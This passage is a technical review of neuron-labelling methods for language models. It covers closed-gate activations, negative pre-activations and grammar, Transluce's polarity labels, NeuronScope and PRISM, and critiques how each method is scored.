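This is only one neuron, so it can't show how common closed gates are in general. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured ten gated models and found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token. Closed gates therefore produce most activations in these models, but rarely the strongest ones.

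In many language models, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer added to the token's list. Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced most of this cancellation to the combined effect of these small activations from closed gates. If a neuron's output weights point in a similar direction to its input weights, an open gate adds more of whatever the input weights detect. A closed gate reverses the sign, so the neuron subtracts a little of it. When the researchers set the closed-gate activations in one layer to zero, the cosine between that layer's contribution and the previous layer's rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in a small Qwen model and from −0.22 to +0.03 in a small Llama model. A cosine of −1 means that the contributions point in opposite directions, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

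This cancellation depends very little on content. In the six models where it was strongest, the next layer reduced the previous layer's contributions and random vectors with the same statistics by about the same amount. A tool looking for a concept behind these activations would probably find nothing useful, much as La Rosa and colleagues found mostly default labels for the weakest activations in image networks.

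Weak activations can matter to a model without having a meaning that a label could describe. Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually removed them while training the two small models further, so that the models had time to adapt. The models still ended up worse at predicting text, by 0.165 and 0.341 nats per token, which corresponds to rises of about 18% and 41% in perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token).

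### Zeroing the negative pre-activations

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests whether negative pre-activations have a more specific function in a small set of neurons. In a gated model, the pre-activation it studies is the gate reading, the number that enters SiLU.

They first ran each model on Wikipedia text and recorded every neuron's pre-activations. They rescaled each neuron's values to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then measured how far their distribution was from a normal distribution using the Wasserstein distance. This is roughly the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the probability moved times the distance it moves. They selected the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest Wasserstein distance. The distributions of such neurons often have several peaks in the negative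 range, and the neurons tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. Selecting neurons directly by how much their pre-activations differ on similar inputs led to the same overall result in Llama 3.1 8B.

The intervention set each selected neuron's pre-activation to zero whenever it was negative. The main tests used three gated models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers studied training in the older Pythia models, which are ungated. Zeroing the negative pre-activations of 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and 5% was enough to double it in Qwen. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

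The researchers then tested grammar with two sets of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs on a wide range of grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs on subject-verb agreement, reflexive words such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context.

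A model with a higher perplexity might do worse on any test, so a second control raised perplexity by about the same amount by changing the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distance. This required changing 40% of neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% selected | 1% random | Matched perplexity |
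|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, and neither control caused a comparable drop. This is strong evidence that both models need the selected neurons' negative pre-activations for at least some kinds of grammar. BLiMP scores fell by only 2 to 5 points, so most grammatical knowledge survived. In Llama, the damage mainly affected function words, such as determiners and auxiliary verbs, and changes to early layers did the most harm.

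Kong and colleagues also ran eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common sense. Llama's average score fell by about 4 points when they changed the selected neurons and by 11 points under the matched control, the reverse of the pattern for grammar. Mistral's average fell by 1 and 8 points, respectively. This contrast makes it unlikely that the selected neurons matter more for every ability. Qwen didn't show the contrast. Its average fell by 2.0 and 1.7 points, and the gap between the two changes was also small on the grammar tests.

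Kong and colleagues also tested reversing the sign of SiLU's negative outputs while keeping their size. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, which was worse than removing the same neurons' positive pre-activations. They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. The size of the increase supports this, but the comparison with zeroing the negative outputs is weaker evidence than it seems. Changing −0.28 to +0.28 moves the value twice as far as changing it to 0, so some extra damage is likely anyway.

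The study doesn't show that negative activations in gated models have a meaning of their own, because a negative pre-activation is not the same as a negative activation. In the first table of this section, the intervention would change both −0.56 and +0.56 to zero but leave −5.7 unchanged. It therefore removes weak activations of both signs and keeps the strong negative ones, which are what tools with a label for each polarity describe. The researchers showed that the models use negative pre-activations, but they didn't write or test labels for them, and a model can use values for which nobody has a good description.

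One of their examples suggests that dividing by sign may sometimes be too coarse. They examined a neuron in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B, a model in which the pre-activation and the activation always have the same sign, and looked for similar inputs that produced very different values. In eight of the ten most extreme pairs, both values were negative. Many of the pairs involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". GELU reduces the more negative value in such a pair to almost zero but preserves some of the less negative one, so part of the difference reaches the next layer. A single label for this neuron's negative side would give both words the same description, even though the neuron responds to them differently.

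## Tests that predict a neuron's activations from its label

Two later pipelines score labels by simulation, as Bills and colleagues did, but give a neuron more than one label. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce released a database with separate labels for the positive and negative activations of every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. NeuronScope, published in January 2026, writes a separate label for each condition that seems to produce high activations. Both pipelines score each label on its own, so a neuron's labels can all score well but overlap or miss much of what it does.

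### A label for each polarity

To build Transluce's database, Choi, Huang and colleagues (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024) ran Llama on chat conversations and web pages, cut to at most 95 tokens each. They used a third of these texts for exemplars, a third to choose between candidate labels, and a third for final tests. For each neuron, they collected the texts with the strongest positive activations and, separately, those with the strongest negative ones.

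A neuron's positive and negative exemplars were often related. One neuron's most negative exemplars mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while one of its most positive exemplars is about beers from the east coast. Choi and colleagues call this a West/East coast neuron. A single label written from both sets might be "US regions", but a reader couldn't tell from it which places give positive activations.

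The names of the two coasts are also an inexact description. The positive side may respond to the idea of "east" more than to the East Coast. Another positive exemplar is about skiing in the Eastern Sierra, which is in California, and a third contains a timestamp with "-0500", the offset for US Eastern time in winter.

The explainer writes a label after reading 10 to 20 exemplars from one side, positive or negative. OpenAI had listed every token next to its activation, which breaks up the text. Choi and colleagues instead put double curly brackets around the most active tokens and got higher-scoring labels. They also asked for many candidate labels and varied the exemplars each time, because candidates differ greatly in quality. For the positive side of neuron 8883 in layer 31, five candidates scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB".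 The worst is "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation".

Scoring so many candidates with a large prompted model would have been too slow and expensive. Choi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a simulator, training it further on this one task. It predicts activations on the same 0 to 10 scale as OpenAI's simulator.

A simulator should be trained on accurate labels, but the team needed a simulator to find out which labels were accurate. So they trained a first simulator on about 2,100 neurons with randomly chosen candidate labels. They then used it to pick the best candidates for a new sample of 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

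The pipeline also uses distillation, which here means training an explainer to directly write the kind of label that would otherwise be found by sampling many candidates and selecting the best. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 candidates for each side of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it to produce the best candidate for each side from the exemplars. They estimated that the original model would need 150 candidates to match the fine-tuned model's best of 50. For the database, they sampled 25 candidates per side from the fine-tuned explainer and kept the one with the highest simulation score.

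Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, so the database has 917,504 labels, two for each neuron. Writing the candidates cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, or about $0.046 per neuron. These figures leave out the search for exemplars, which *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, Transluce's guide to the code, puts at about 64 hours on two GPUs. That would add about $230 at the same hourly price. Transluce has also published an explainer and the simulator.

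### The comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues compared their labels with a person's on 100 randomly chosen neurons, using one randomly chosen polarity of each. Four people first labelled a few neurons. The one with consistently higher scores, a co-author of the study, then labelled all 100. This expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could revise a label after seeing its simulation score. On average, the expert spent 3.6 minutes and wrote three labels per neuron.

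On held-out texts, the automated labels averaged 0.61 and the human labels 0.55. The automated label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

The simulator was fine-tuned on labels from a similar explainer, which might have given the automated labels an advantage. To check this, the team scored the labels again with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model that they prompted but did not fine-tune. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the human ones, and the automated label scored higher for 65 neurons. The gap narrowed only from 0.06 to 0.04, so the simulator's fine-tuning probably explains at most a small part of it.

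In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a December 2024 talk, Steinhardt called the labels "at or slightly above human quality". That fairly describes the scores, but the explainer had 25 attempts at each label and the expert had about three.

A small difference in score can also come from wording alone. For one neuron, the automated label scored 0.83 and the human label 0.74, although both described the neuron as responding to terms from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward. The human label also listed seven examples, including general words such as "efficiency" and "training", which may have led the simulator to predict activity in the wrong places.

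The fall from 0.61 to 0.38 is more important than the gap between the human and automated labels. The labels didn't change, so a simulation score depends heavily on the simulator used. Part of the fall probably comes from the larger model's weaker predictions, since Choi and colleagues did little to improve its prompt. But they warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't recognize. A label could then score well without being informative to a person.

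Scoring each neuron with another neuron's label would show how much the simulator can predict from the text alone, but the study doesn't report this control. The bad candidate labels for neuron 8883 scored near zero, which suggests that the simulator does rely on the label, at least in that case.

### What separate scores miss

Choi and colleagues score a positive label on the neuron's 20 most positive held-out texts and a negative label on the 20 most negative. They add five random texts to each set to penalize labels that are too broad.

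This procedure tests each label only on its own side, so it can't show whether the two labels distinguish positive activations from negative ones. Suppose both sides of the coast neuron had the label "places on a US coast". A simulator would predict activity at the eastern places in the positive set and at the western places in the negative set. Both labels could get high scores, but nobody could use them to predict whether a text about Seattle would produce a positive or a negative activation.

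A small change to the test would show whether the positive and negative labels are distinct. Researchers could give the simulator the most positive and most negative texts together and have it predict activations from each label separately. They could then subtract the negative label's predictions from the positive label's to get a signed prediction for every token, and compare it with the real activation. Predictions from identical labels would cancel to zero everywhere, while accurate and distinct labels would still score well.

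Language models can already predict related signed values. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later project from Transluce and Stanford, labels groups of neurons that contribute to a model's answer. It reuses Transluce's explainer and simulator to describe which input tokens influence a group. For the group's effect on possible next tokens, it uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict scores from −10 to 10. On questions about state capitals, the automated labels for these effects had an average correlation of 0.81 across eight groups. The scores measured effects on the output rather than activations, but the result suggests that a signed scale is practical.

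The scoring set also contains almost no moderate activations. An example command in Transluce's guide searches a million texts, of which the top 20 are 0.002%. Oikarinen and Weng found that even a much larger share of top images accounted for little of an image neuron's total effect. That may not hold for language models, but it is reason to doubt that such a small sample represents most of what a neuron does.

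Choi and colleagues found this problem in practice. Some neurons that mattered to a model's answer had activations well below their top range, where the labels may not apply. Neurons with labels about the Bible were active on unrelated texts. The team suggests superposition as a possible cause and says that the pipeline could be extended to weaker activations.

The random texts are only a weak check on false labels. Choi and colleagues used five, no more than OpenAI did, so a rare word that the label wrongly includes is still unlikely to appear in them. It could appear in a top text only if it happened to be near something that activates the neuron.

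### The polarity labels in later work

Transluce and Stanford researchers have since used the labels to study circuits, small sets of neurons that together account for much of a model's behaviour on a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels. Those 23 neurons fell into six groups, such as neurons related to Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals.

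Of the 23 neurons, 13 appear in the circuit with their negative label. A database with only positive labels would not have described what these 13 were doing on this question. The share is close to half, which makes sense because the choice of which side counts as positive is partly a convention.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 is one of the 13. According to its negative label, it responds to "is" when the text refers to state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions. Changing this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. This is good evidence that the neuron's negative activations matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about the typical label, because the researchers selected these neurons partly for how meaningful their labels were.

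The same study also allows a rough check of the labels against a human reading. The researchers looked for neurons that help Llama choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "the secretaries near the cars have", and read the exemplars of five important ones themselves. The paper prints only the opening words of Transluce's labels, which the table compares with the researchers' readings.

| Neuron | Polarity | Opening of the automated label | Human reading |
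|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, 11158 | + | occurrences of "it" and "may" | the English pronoun "it" |
| Layer 30, 11158 | − | a token in Cyrillic script | Russian nouns and pronouns |
| Layer 30, 13476 | + | specific names of scholars | the end of a phrase such as "Chen and Sandino" |
| Layer 30, 13476 | − | a word associated with actions | plural verbs and nouns in other languages |
| Layer 29, 10537 | + | tokens in Cyrillic script | before forms of "be", such as Dutch "zijn" |
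| Layer 29, 10537 | − | tokens indicating actions | before forms of "be", such as English "'m" |
| Layer 19, 12056 | + | the token "podem" (Portuguese for "they can") | plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese |
| Layer 19, 12056 | − | direct references to objects or concepts | plural subjects in English |
| Layer 17, 4140 | + | words indicating qualities or categories | plural nouns in many languages |
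| Layer 17, 4140 | − | the plural suffix "-ink" | – |

Researchers interpreted both the positive and negative activations of four neurons, and in each neuron the two sides share a grammatical theme. Neuron 13476 seems to respond to plurals on both sides, in English when the activation is positive and in other languages when it is negative. This fits how gated neurons work, since a shared condition can open the gate while the input reading decides the sign. But nobody measured the gate and input readings separately for these neurons, and the researchers knew the task was about singular and plural, which may have made them more likely to notice that pattern.

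The automated labels mostly miss the shared theme. A reader given "names of scholars" and "a word associated with actions" would probably conclude that neuron 13476 mixes two unrelated meanings. Writing the labels separately can therefore make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. An explainer given both sets of exemplars at once might identify what they have in common, and could still write a label for each side.

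The pipeline's highlighting may contribute to such mistakes, because the brackets mark where a neuron is active but not which earlier words caused the activation. An explainer given brackets around the second name in "Chen and Sandino" may describe the name and leave out the "and" that makes the phrase plural. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues traced the causes for 128 neurons in each layer of Llama, using top exemplars of both signs. The eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers.

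### NeuronScope's labels for each condition

Transluce's method still gives each polarity only one label, so a polarity with several meanings has the same problems as any neuron with a single label. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to separate these meanings in *NeuronScope*. Their method has four parts, which they call agents. Three are GPT-4o with different instructions, and the fourth is a clustering program.

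The hypothesis agent reads the texts that most activate a neuron and drafts broad explanations, which should include every plausible pattern. The decomposition agent then splits the drafts into single conditions, each written as a full sentence that begins with words such as "This neuron activates when".

Next, the clustering agent groups similar sentences. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar content get similar lists. HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then finds groups of at least two sentences. The method keeps only the sentence closest to the centre of each group.

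The refinement agent then tries to improve each remaining sentence. It uses the earlier versions and their simulation scores to write eight new versions, then keeps the one with the highest score. It does this for up to five rounds. The scores come from a simulator that, like Transluce's, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four layers each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. All three models have gated MLPs, but the method uses only texts with high activations, so it appears to leave out negative activations. In each layer, they chose the 200 neurons that were active most often, which is about 1.4% of the layer in Llama. Neurons that are active on many texts may well respond to more things than other neurons do, so the number of labels they get isn't a good estimate for neurons in general.

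The table shows the average number of labels per neuron and the average simulation scores.

| Model | Layer | Labels per neuron | Score without refinement | Score with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 5.05 | 0.453 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 5.53 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 4.70 | 0.464 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 4.48 | 0.364 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 2.48 | 0.600 | 0.663 |
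| Gemma 2 2B | 9 | 2.49 | 0.539 | 0.620 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 2.22 | 0.517 | 0.619 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25 | 2.32 | 0.452 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 2.29 | 0.489 | 0.589 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9 | 2.37 | 0.469 | 0.567 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18 | 2.26 | 0.461 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 | 2.42 | 0.475 | 0.574 |

### Whether refinement or extra labels helped

Liu and colleagues say that NeuronScope's explanations have significantly higher correlations than "single-pass baselines". The only baseline with scores is NeuronScope without the refinement agent. Both versions give each neuron the same number of labels, so the comparison can show whether rewriting labels helps, but not whether several labels are better than one. Liu and colleagues also print NeuronScope's labels for five Llama neurons beside those from Choi and colleagues' method, but give no scores.

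Even the benefit of rewriting is uncertain. Without refinement, the method picks a sentence by its position in a group, regardless of its score, while refinement can try up to 40 new versions and keep the best. Choi and colleagues found that taking the best of more candidates raises the score even when the explainer gets no feedback. A fairer baseline would generate 40 rewrites without showing the agent earlier scores and keep the best one.

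Choosing the best of many versions also inflates the score if researchers use the same texts to choose the version and to report its score. The paper describes its scoring texts as a validation split and doesn't mention a separate test set. In Choi and colleagues' data, the scores of labels chosen from 25 candidates differed by 0.04 on average between the texts used to choose them and new texts, and were often slightly lower on the new texts. The gains in Llama are only 0.047 to 0.056, so this effect could account for much of them. The gains of about 0.1 in Qwen are harder to explain this way.

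The scores for Gemma and Qwen may not be comparable with those for Llama. The guide to Transluce's code says that the simulator and the model under study must use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, but Llama, Gemma and Qwen have different tokenizers. If one model treats "Stillwater" as a single token and another cuts it in two, their activations don't line up. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they handled this, so the higher scores aren't good evidence that neurons in Gemma are easier to describe than those in Llama.

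The paper also doesn't make clear which texts each label was tested on. Its formula scores a label on the texts that belong to that label's meaning, but its method never sorts the texts by meaning, so each label was probably tested on all of a neuron's scoring texts. If so, five perfect labels for five separate and equally common meanings could score no more than about 0.45 each, because each would miss four-fifths of the neuron's activity. The average in layer 5 of Llama is 0.508, which is above this limit. Neurons with fewer labels can score higher and raise the average, so this doesn't prove that the labels overlap, but it is a reason to examine them closely.

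### Whether the labels describe separate meanings

NeuronScope clusters sentences that GPT-4o wrote about the texts, not the texts themselves. Two very differently worded sentences can describe the same activations. For example, one might mention the start of a comment in Python and the other the symbol "#", which starts a Python comment.

This happened with neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, which Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the whole process. The neuron has six final labels, all about computer code. Three are about "#" or the start of a comment, and the others are about the plus sign, faulty code and unfinished code. In one of the original drafts, the neuron responds to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", which is the only clearly different meaning in the example. The decomposition agent turned this into two conditions, but none of the final labels mentions calculation.

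The highlighting causes another problem in this example. According to one of the final labels, the neuron responds to unusual or missing content inside double curly brackets. NeuronScope's drafts show these brackets around highlighted tokens, such as "Select", as in Transluce's format. GPT-4o almost certainly mistook the markers for part of the code. The mistake remained after decomposition, clustering and refinement, although a check against the original texts could have caught it.

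Neuron 12085, also in layer 5, shows a different kind of overlap. Choi and colleagues' method describes it as responding to certain US cities, including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman and Stillwater. NeuronScope gives it three labels: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions or events, and any town in the world. Rolla belongs to the second group, and the second group belongs to the third, so the labels are narrower and broader descriptions of one pattern rather than three separate meanings. The cities in Choi and colleagues' label all have universities, so "US university towns" might be enough.

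Other examples in the paper are similar. A neuron in layer 10 has labels for "traits", "common" and shared features in general. Another has labels for actions in a set order, "succession", and "combo" when it refers to combining two particular items from a video game. The last label seems to describe a single exemplar. A neuron in layer 5 has groups for deliberately misspelled words, irregular strings of letters and unusual runs of vowels or consonants. These are all variations on unusual spelling, though the distinctions may be useful. None of the eight neurons the paper presents in detail has meanings as unrelated as peacocks and vans, which O'Mahony and colleagues found in an image neuron.

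The number of labels is a poor measure of how many meanings a neuron has, because it depends on how many drafts GPT-4o writes, how finely it splits them and how HDBSCAN groups the sentences. Llama's neurons get about twice as many labels as those in the other two models, and the paper doesn't explain why. The researchers suggest that neurons become more polysemantic in deeper layers, but the average number of labels doesn't support this. It falls from 5.05 in layer 5 to 4.48 in layer 31 in Llama, and hardly changes in the other models.

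Refinement can't correct the number of labels, because the method fixes it beforehand. It can also add unhelpful words. In one refined label, "Rolla" activates the neuron while "consistently producing significant activation patterns across diverse contexts", a phrase that doesn't help identify which texts activate it. Such phrases may have survived because the agent was optimizing the simulator's score, not the label's clarity.

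The simulator could also detect overlapping labels, since it already predicts an activation at every token for each label. If two labels give nearly the same predictions on a broad sample of text, they are probably two versions of one label. Grouping labels by their predictions would put the comment and "#" labels together, whatever their wording. This grouping would work less well if the sample contained only top-activating texts. If a neuron responds only to university towns, its top texts will mostly mention university towns, so "any town" and "university towns" will give the same predictions.

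For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that the broadest label is true. Suppose neuron 12085 responds only to US university towns, and researchers score its labels on 20 top texts and five random ones, as Choi and colleagues did. The top texts contain 40 active tokens, all in the names of such towns, and the random texts contain three tokens from the names of other towns. A simulator that perfectly followed the false label "any town in the world" would be wrong on only those three tokens and score about 0.96. Sentences about Oslo, Lima and other cities would expose the mistake, but a neuron's top texts are unlikely to contain them.

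## Tests on new text written to match each label

Testing a label on new text can expose it as false. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues have a language model write texts that fit a label, then measure the neuron's real activations on those texts, without needing a simulator.

### How PRISM writes five labels

Kopf and colleagues ran each language model on texts from C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, with every text cut or padded to 512 tokens. They averaged a neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text and kept 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages. This covers a wider range of strong activations than taking only the highest.

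Because PRISM averages a neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text, it will tend to find texts that keep the neuron slightly active throughout, and it may miss single words that activate the neuron strongly. For example, a text with an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the other 511 averages 0.02, so it ranks below a text with an activation of 0.1 on every token.

PRISM next computes a sentence embedding for each of the 1,000 whole texts, much as NeuronScope does for each condition. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the texts into exactly five groups. K-means assigns each text to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

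Finally, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 texts with the highest average activations in each group and writes one label for the group. Square brackets mark tokens whose activations are positive and in the top 10% for that text. PRISM doesn't label negative activations. Gemini is instructed to give overarching concepts and not to quote words from the texts. This seems a poor instruction for neurons that respond to particular words, since the best label may simply be the word.

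The paper's main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47, the last layer of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI had listed it as "possibly monosemantic". Its labels in the paper's diagrams include "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns". Kopf and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to a very diverse range of concepts.

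These labels could also describe a neuron with fewer meanings. "A" and "an" often come before quantities and time periods, as in "a dozen" or "a week", and such phrases are common in personal stories. "Personal experiences or opinions" may describe the kind of page where the neuron is active rather than what activates it. The benchmark used layers 0, 20 and 40 of GPT-2 XL, so its average scores don't include this neuron.

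Labelling takes about nine minutes per neuron on one GPU, so labelling every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B would take nearly eight years of GPU time. This makes PRISM more practical for studying selected neurons than for building a database.

### Comparing the new texts with control texts

For each label, Gemini writes ten new texts of up to 512 tokens. The controls are 1,000 random texts from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook passages, blog posts and stories that another language model wrote. The researchers again average the neuron's activation over each text, which gives ten values for the label, *A*₁, and 1,000 for the controls, *A*₀. The main score is the AUC:

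$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the new text has the higher activation and 0 otherwise, so the AUC is the share of the 10,000 pairs in which the new text activates the neuron more than the control does. A score of 1 means every new text activates the neuron more than every control, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

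The second score is the mean activation difference, or MAD. It measures how far the new texts' average lies above the controls' average, in units of the controls' standard deviation *s*₀:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar A_1-\bar A_0}{s_0}$$

If the controls average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the new texts average 0.12, the MAD is 2. A few extreme activations can change the MAD a lot, so the AUC is more reliable.

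Both scores measure whether a label is true, but not whether a neuron's labels cover everything it responds to. Five differently worded labels for one of the neuron's meanings could all score close to 1.

Some correct labels will also score badly because the controls fit them too. Almost any 512-token English text contains "a" or "an" before a noun, so texts written for "indefinite articles before contextual nouns" would probably activate neuron 3815 little more than the controls do, even if it responded to nothing else. The test works best for labels that name a topic, because most controls will be about something else.

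### The benchmark results

Kopf and colleagues tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 20 from each of three layers. For PRISM, they reported both the score of a neuron's best label and the average score of its five labels. The table gives the mean AUC with 95% confidence intervals. The Output-Centric method also uses evidence about a neuron's effect on the model's output. MaxAct uses PRISM's prompt to generate one label from the five texts with the highest activations.

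| Labels | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.71 (0.63–0.78) |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) | 0.52 (0.48–0.55) |
| OpenAI's single labels | 0.64 (0.56–0.73) | – |
| Transluce's labels | – | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) |
| MaxAct | – | 0.54 (0.46–0.63) |

The published table also has a MaxAct score for GPT-2 XL, but it is identical to the GPT-2 Small score and almost certainly belongs to that model. The score includes a figure of 11.86%, which is 7 out of 59, and the GPT-2 Small test used 59 units while the GPT-2 XL test used 60.

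The paper uses best-of-five scores to claim that PRISM's labels are more accurate, and the researchers repeated the claim on the same basis in a 2026 talk, also called *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. The average scores don't support this claim. In GPT-2 XL, PRISM's average label did about as well as OpenAI's single label from 2023. In Llama, it did no better than guessing, and the other three methods scored slightly higher, although their intervals overlap with PRISM's.

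The MAD results are similar. In GPT-2 XL, 66% of PRISM's labels and 65% of OpenAI's had a positive MAD, meaning the new texts activated the neuron more on average than the controls did. In Llama, the share was 51% for PRISM and 63% for Transluce. At least one of the five PRISM labels had a positive MAD for 82% of the Llama neurons, compared with the 97% expected if each label independently had a 50% chance of a positive MAD.

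### The advantage of choosing the best of five

The best of five scores will usually be higher than a single score, even if none of the labels is right. With only ten new texts, the AUC of a label unrelated to the neuron is typically about 0.09 above or below 0.5, and the best of five such scores averages about 0.61.

Kopf and colleagues measured this advantage with a control in which they gave each GPT-2 XL neuron labels that PRISM had written for other neurons and repeated the test. In a second control, they kept the labelling step but replaced the high-activation texts with random ones and shuffled the highlights.

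| GPT-2 XL | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's labels | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
| Labels from other neurons | 0.65 (0.56–0.74) | 0.52 (0.48–0.57) |
| Labels from random texts | 0.68 (0.59–0.76) | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) |

The best of five random labels taken from other neurons scored 0.65, slightly above the 0.64 of OpenAI's labels, so the comparison is unfair to OpenAI's method.

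PRISM's labels still did better than the random ones, by 0.20 for the best label and 0.13 for the average, and the intervals don't overlap in either case. This is good evidence that PRISM's labels for GPT-2 XL contain information about the neurons.

This result is weaker evidence that the neurons have several meanings. If the best label averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average 0.60. The same calculation for labels from other neurons gives 0.49. Some neurons therefore probably have more than one label that works, but the averages don't show how many, or whether the working labels describe different things. In Llama, the other four labels average 0.47, so there is no sign that a typical neuron has a second good label.

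There is no random control for Llama. Its average of 0.52 matches the random average in GPT-2 XL, and the interval for its best label overlaps with the interval for the best random label there. A random control in Llama could score higher or lower than the one in GPT-2 XL, but without it, the best label's 0.71 is very weak evidence that the labels are accurate. One possible reason for the weak result is that neurons in a gated model can have large negative activations, which cancel positive ones in the average over a text. GPT-2's activations are never strongly negative, so they don't cancel in this way.

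The researchers also varied the number of groups of texts for GPT-2 XL. With one group, PRISM writes a single label from the 20 highest-scoring of all 1,000 texts, which gives a much better single-label baseline than OpenAI's older labels.

| Labels per neuron | Best label | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 (0.66–0.83) | 0.75 (0.66–0.83) |
| 3 | 0.82 (0.74–0.89) | 0.69 (0.64–0.74) |
| 5 | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
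| 10 | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) | 0.61 (0.58–0.64) |

The single label scored higher than the average of five, and the average fell each time the number of labels increased. Kopf and colleagues attribute this to coherent patterns splitting into groups that are hard to tell apart. The average would fall somewhat even without such splitting, because with several groups, most labels come from texts that activate the neuron less strongly than the top 20 overall, and text that fits those labels will probably activate it less too.

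A fair comparison would also give the single-label method five attempts. Gemini could write five different labels from the same undivided set of texts, and the researchers could use one set of new texts to choose the best label and another to score it. They would need to choose and score PRISM's best label in the same way.

Choosing the best of five random labels raised their score by 0.13, which gives a rough idea of how much the single-label methods would gain from five tries. The same increase would lift PRISM's single label from 0.75 to 0.88, above the 0.85 of the five-group version, and OpenAI's label from 0.64 to 0.77. The real increase would probably be smaller, because five labels for the same texts would resemble each other more than labels from unrelated neurons do. But PRISM's single label needs only 0.10 to match the five-group version, so the benchmark doesn't show whether grouping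 the texts helped at all.

The choice of language model matters less. When Qwen3 32B, an open model, wrote the labels instead of Gemini, the best-of-five score was again 0.85. Using other models to write the test texts lowered the scores slightly but did not change the methods' ranking.

### Labels for weaker and negative activations

Kopf and colleagues also examined texts from each quarter of a neuron's activation range. The top quarter gave scores close to those from the top 1%, and the lower quarters gave lower scores. The researchers take this as evidence that stronger activations lead to better labels.

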